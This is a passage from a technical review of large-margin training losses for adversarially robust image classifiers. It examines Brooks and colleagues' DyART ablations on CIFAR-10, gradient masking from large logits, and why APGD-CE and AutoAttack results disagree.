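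The lead over adversarial training grows to 52% and 64% under the high-confidence attack, but that attack measures the distance to a point well beyond the boundary. Matyasko and Chau showed the resulting images to people and asked which digit they saw. For the ordinary fully connected network, people chose the network's wrong answer for 0.6% of the images, compared with 19% for adversarial training and 60% for the margin objective. For the convolutional networks, the figures were 2.5%, 19% and 82%. To make a margin-trained network confidently wrong, the attack often had to turn the digit into a different one.

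These tests are also limited because the adversarial training used FGSM, an l-infinity attack, while the tests measured l2 distances, and there was no comparison with PGD training. Matyasko and Chau also reduced the Carlini–Wagner attack from 10,000 steps to 1,000, so a longer search might have found smaller perturbations. Their 2018 defense, which trains a second network to tell attacked images from real ones, did better still under all three attacks. It raised the Carlini–Wagner figure to 27.2% and 27.8%, but its test errors, 1.18% and 0.93%, were higher than those of the margin objective.

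### The loss under AutoAttack

Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the large margin loss to find out which ones account for DyART's robustness. All their networks used VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional architecture, and were tested on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. They applied the loss only at the input and only to the rival class with the highest logit.

The added parts were the burn-in, the exponential penalty, the soft boundary, and a distance found by searching with FAB instead of using the linear estimate.

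For the original loss, they tried several learning rates and batch sizes, and margin weights λ of 10, 15, 20 and 25. A λ of 25 worked best. They trained for 200 epochs and kept the checkpoint from the epoch with the highest accuracy against 20-step PGD on 1,024 validation images. For each method except cross-entropy, the table shows the model they selected for its accuracy under APGD-CE. They selected the cross-entropy model for its clean accuracy.

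| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Large margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, λ = 1000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With searched distance | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With searched distance and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
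| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The exponential penalty at λ = 1000 loses almost all of its robust accuracy when the attack changes from APGD-CE to AutoAttack, while DyART loses only 0.28 points. Under APGD-CE alone, the penalty appears to be the best method by far, leading DyART by 16 points in robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is also 11 points higher than DyART's.

### Why the two attacks disagree

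APGD-CE is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. For about 49% of the test images, the other three attacks found a class change within 8/255 that APGD-CE had missed on the λ = 1000 network. Each of these is an actual image that the network misclassifies, so the network is certainly vulnerable. It is unclear why APGD-CE missed them.

Robust accuracy normally differs somewhat between attacks. Croce and Hein ran APGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% when the attack maximized the cross-entropy, and 48.53% when it maximized a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. A difference of 49 points is about nine times as large as this 5.47-point gap.

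The likely explanation is gradient masking, and large logits are one possible cause. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i,

where y is the true class, z_i is the logit of class i and p_i is its probability. The first term tells the attack how to lower the true logit, and the others tell it how to raise the rivals. When the network is very confident, every coefficient is close to zero.

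Small gradients alone don't stop an l-infinity attack, because it uses only their signs. The trouble starts with rounding. The table below multiplies the logits of the earlier cat image by 10 and by 100, and gives the coefficients in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Logits for cat, dog, frog | 1 − p for cat | p for dog | What the attack can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.064 | 0.047 | All the logits |
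| 40, 10, 0 | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | The rival logits only |
| 400, 100, 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

In the second row, the attack can still raise the dog logit, but it no longer has a direction for lowering the cat logit. In the third row, it has no direction to follow.

The targeted APGD attack in AutoAttack avoids this by maximizing a ratio of logit differences. In its simplest form, the ratio is

−(true logit − highest rival logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

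For the cat image, this is −3/4 in all three rows, so multiplying the logits doesn't change it. AutoAttack's version replaces the highest rival with a chosen target class and changes the denominator slightly.

#### Did the logits grow?

Because the denominator is fixed, the network can lower its loss by enlarging its logits, as the earlier derivation showed. For a correctly classified image whose linearized distance d is below the target, multiplying all the logits by 1 + ε, for small ε > 0, appears to lower the hinge term by λdε.

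At d = 0.01, or about 2.5/255, the push toward larger logits has a strength of 0.25 for λ = 25 and 10 for λ = 1000. The exponential penalty reduces the second figure only slightly, to about 9.7 at DyART's setting of α = 3. The cross-entropy term opposes this push when the network misclassifies a training image. For a two-class image whose correct logit is 5 below the wrong one, the opposing push has a strength of about 5. That would offset the push from about twenty correctly classified images at λ = 25, but less than that from one at λ = 1000.

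The exponential penalty removes another restraint on the size of the logits. Misclassified images push the logits down in the hinge version, but the exponential version leaves them out of the margin term, so only images that push the logits up remain in it.

The results fit this account. With the exponential penalty, raising λ from 25 to 1000 increased accuracy under APGD-CE from 26.78% to 49.26%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed. But the account is an inference, because Brooks and colleagues don't report the size of the logits or gradients.

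One of their DyART models is harder to explain in this way. It had the highest clean accuracy of the DyART runs, at 84.89%, and scored 18.77% under APGD-CE but only 0.01% under AutoAttack. DyART's margin term rewards larger logits only to a limited extent, through the soft boundary. Its cross-entropy term can also enlarge them once the network fits the training images, but cross-entropy alone did not produce this gap in the ordinary network, which scored 0% under both attacks.

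The gap between class scores could also have become flat around the images, which would make a gradient attack unreliable even if the logits were moderate. Ding and colleagues saw flat losses weaken PGD during their own boundary-based training.

Dividing the logits by a constant would help separate these explanations. Croce and Hein made PGD effective against another CIFAR-10 model with this change alone. If it also brought the accuracy of the λ = 1000 network of Brooks and colleagues close to 0% under APGD-CE, large logits would be the main cause. If the accuracy stayed near 49%, the attack would be failing because the gradients of the logits themselves are misleading.

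The published table gives only AutoAttack's combined result. Reporting its four components separately would also help. Success by targeted APGD would mean the network's logits still contain useful gradients. If only the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded, the problem would lie deeper in the network.

#### The effect of choosing models by APGD-CE

The selection procedure could have made the disagreement worse. Brooks and colleagues stopped training by accuracy under PGD and then chose among the runs by accuracy under APGD-CE. Both APGD-CE and PGD as Mądry and colleagues defined it maximize the cross-entropy, so a network that masks its cross-entropy gradients does well at both stages. The procedure could have chosen such a network over a less masked one with a little real robustness.

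Every variant of the large margin loss also scored 0% under AutoAttack among the models chosen for clean accuracy, which gives no sign that the selection procedure hid much robustness. But neither group was chosen with AutoAttack, so the runs left out of the table might include a slightly more robust network.

### The conclusions about burn-in and the exponential penalty

Brooks and colleagues conclude that a burn-in and a heavier penalty on small margins both improve robustness, but they also note that no variant of the large margin loss gained meaningfully under AutoAttack. This undermines both conclusions, because the improvements appear only under APGD-CE, the attack that failed. The burn-in raised accuracy under APGD-CE from 14.29% to 27.64%, but neither network was robust.

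It is unclear whether the burn-in improves resistance even to APGD-CE. The burn-in model with the best clean accuracy scored 13.30%, about the same as the loss without a burn-in. The two burn-in models therefore differ by as much as the supposed improvement, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of this is chance.

At λ = 25, the exponential penalty scored slightly below the hinge with burn-in. Its score increased greatly only when λ rose to 1000, and the hinge was not run at that value. The hinge worked best at λ = 25, the highest value tried for it, so it might have scored higher with a larger λ.

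The fortyfold increase in λ is a simpler explanation for the jump than the shape of the penalty. The shape is unlikely to be the cause, because at DyART's settings the exponential gives nearly equal weight to all margins below the cutoff. Brooks and colleagues, however, take the result as a sign that the exponential eases the conflict between images whose margins compete.

### Does a more accurate distance help?

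The searched distance scored 5.40% under APGD-CE, compared with 14.29% for the linear estimate. Brooks and colleagues conclude that a more accurate margin estimate does not necessarily improve robustness. The result is consistent with that claim, which is cautious when read literally, but the experiment provides little evidence about how useful an accurate distance would be.

Both networks scored 0% under AutoAttack, so the lower score under APGD-CE could mean that the searched distance caused less masking, which would be a limited improvement.

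The gradient matters more. A loss can contain a perfectly accurate distance and still update the weights badly, and the paper does not say how the searched-distance variants computed their gradients. It credits only DyART with the closed-form gradient of the margin. There are several other possibilities:

- If training treats the boundary point x̂ as fixed, the distance ‖x − x̂‖ doesn't contain the weights. Its gradient is zero, so the margin term teaches the network nothing.
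- If training differentiates through every step of the search, the gradient contains second derivatives and takes much more memory. Yan and colleagues did this in Deep Defense.
- If training keeps the old update at the image x and uses the search only to measure the distance, most updates stay the same, because the hinge has the same slope at every distance below the target.

For example, suppose the target is 16/255, the linear estimate is 10/255 and the true distance is 3/255. The hinge is active with either distance, so if its gradient is computed at the image in both cases, correcting the distance changes the reported loss but not the update. The correction would change the update only by making images contribute again when their linear estimate is above the target but their true distance is below it.

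A fair test would compare four networks, pairing the linear and the searched distance with both the old update and the exact margin gradient, and keep everything else the same. The exact gradient needs a boundary point, so the network that combines it with the linear distance would have to use the point where the linear step lands. Without this comparison, we can't generalize from the 5.40% of one implementation to accurate distances in general.

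### What made DyART different

Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART's more accurate margin gradient explains its result under AutoAttack. The theory supports this, since an update computed with the fixed denominator can fail to move the boundary.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of that gradient, though. The nearest variant in the table has the searched distance and the soft boundary, but DyART adds both the exact gradient and the exponential penalty with λ = 1000. Brooks and colleagues also tuned DyART's learning rate and batch size separately, using short runs to pick the ten best settings and then training those in full. Removing only the exact gradient from DyART would have been a more direct test.

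The DyART model with 84.89% clean accuracy also shows that the exact formula is not enough to make a model robust. It had practically no robustness, although it used the same formula as the robust model and came from the same set of runs. Those runs differed in learning rate and batch size, so DyART seems to depend heavily on these settings, at least with VGG-16.

A network also doesn't seem to need the complete formula. MMA training leaves out the division by the slope at the boundary point, yet Xu and colleagues measured 44.0% robust accuracy for it under AutoAttack. Like DyART, it updates the network at points near the boundary instead of at the original image. This may matter more than the exact weights given to the images, although MMA training differs from the large margin loss in other ways, and the two studies used different networks.

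This would also explain why the searched-distance variants failed. If they found boundary points but computed their updates elsewhere, the search added computation without providing its main benefit. The paper doesn't give enough detail to check this.

### How far the 2025 result applies

The 0% result is solid for the networks that Brooks and colleagues tested, but they tested only one architecture, dataset, norm and perturbation size. They also left out two parts of the original method, including the penalty for the other eight rival classes, any of which may have the nearest boundary.

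The 2025 test also omits the penalty at hidden layers, although the all-layer models were more robust in the 2018 MNIST tests. There is little theoretical reason to expect a different outcome with it, because hidden margins alone don't guarantee input margins, and the output penalty could make the masking worse. But nobody seems to have tested the all-layer version with AutoAttack.

The loss may have enlarged the input margins despite this result. If the margin of a typical image grew sixfold, from 0.5/255 to 3/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 could still be zero. Brooks and colleagues report results only at 8/255. Running AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 would reveal an improvement of this size.

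For MNIST, there appears to be no published test of the loss with AutoAttack or an exact solver, so the 90% from 2018 is still an upper limit from a transferred attack. Exact solvers can handle some small MNIST networks, so a stricter test could compare the true margins of a network trained with the large margin loss to those of a cross-entropy network of the same size. It would also show how many of the linearized distances were too large.

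The standard reference for CIFAR-10 is RobustBench, a public benchmark that compares defenses using AutoAttack. In 2024, Bartoldson and co-authors reached about 74% robust accuracy at 8/255 by scaling up adversarial training with much larger networks and many generated training images. DyART's 33.24% on VGG-16 is less than half that figure. Xu and colleagues had earlier done much better with DyART on a wide residual network, and better still with generated images, so much of the gap comes from the network and the data rather than the loss.
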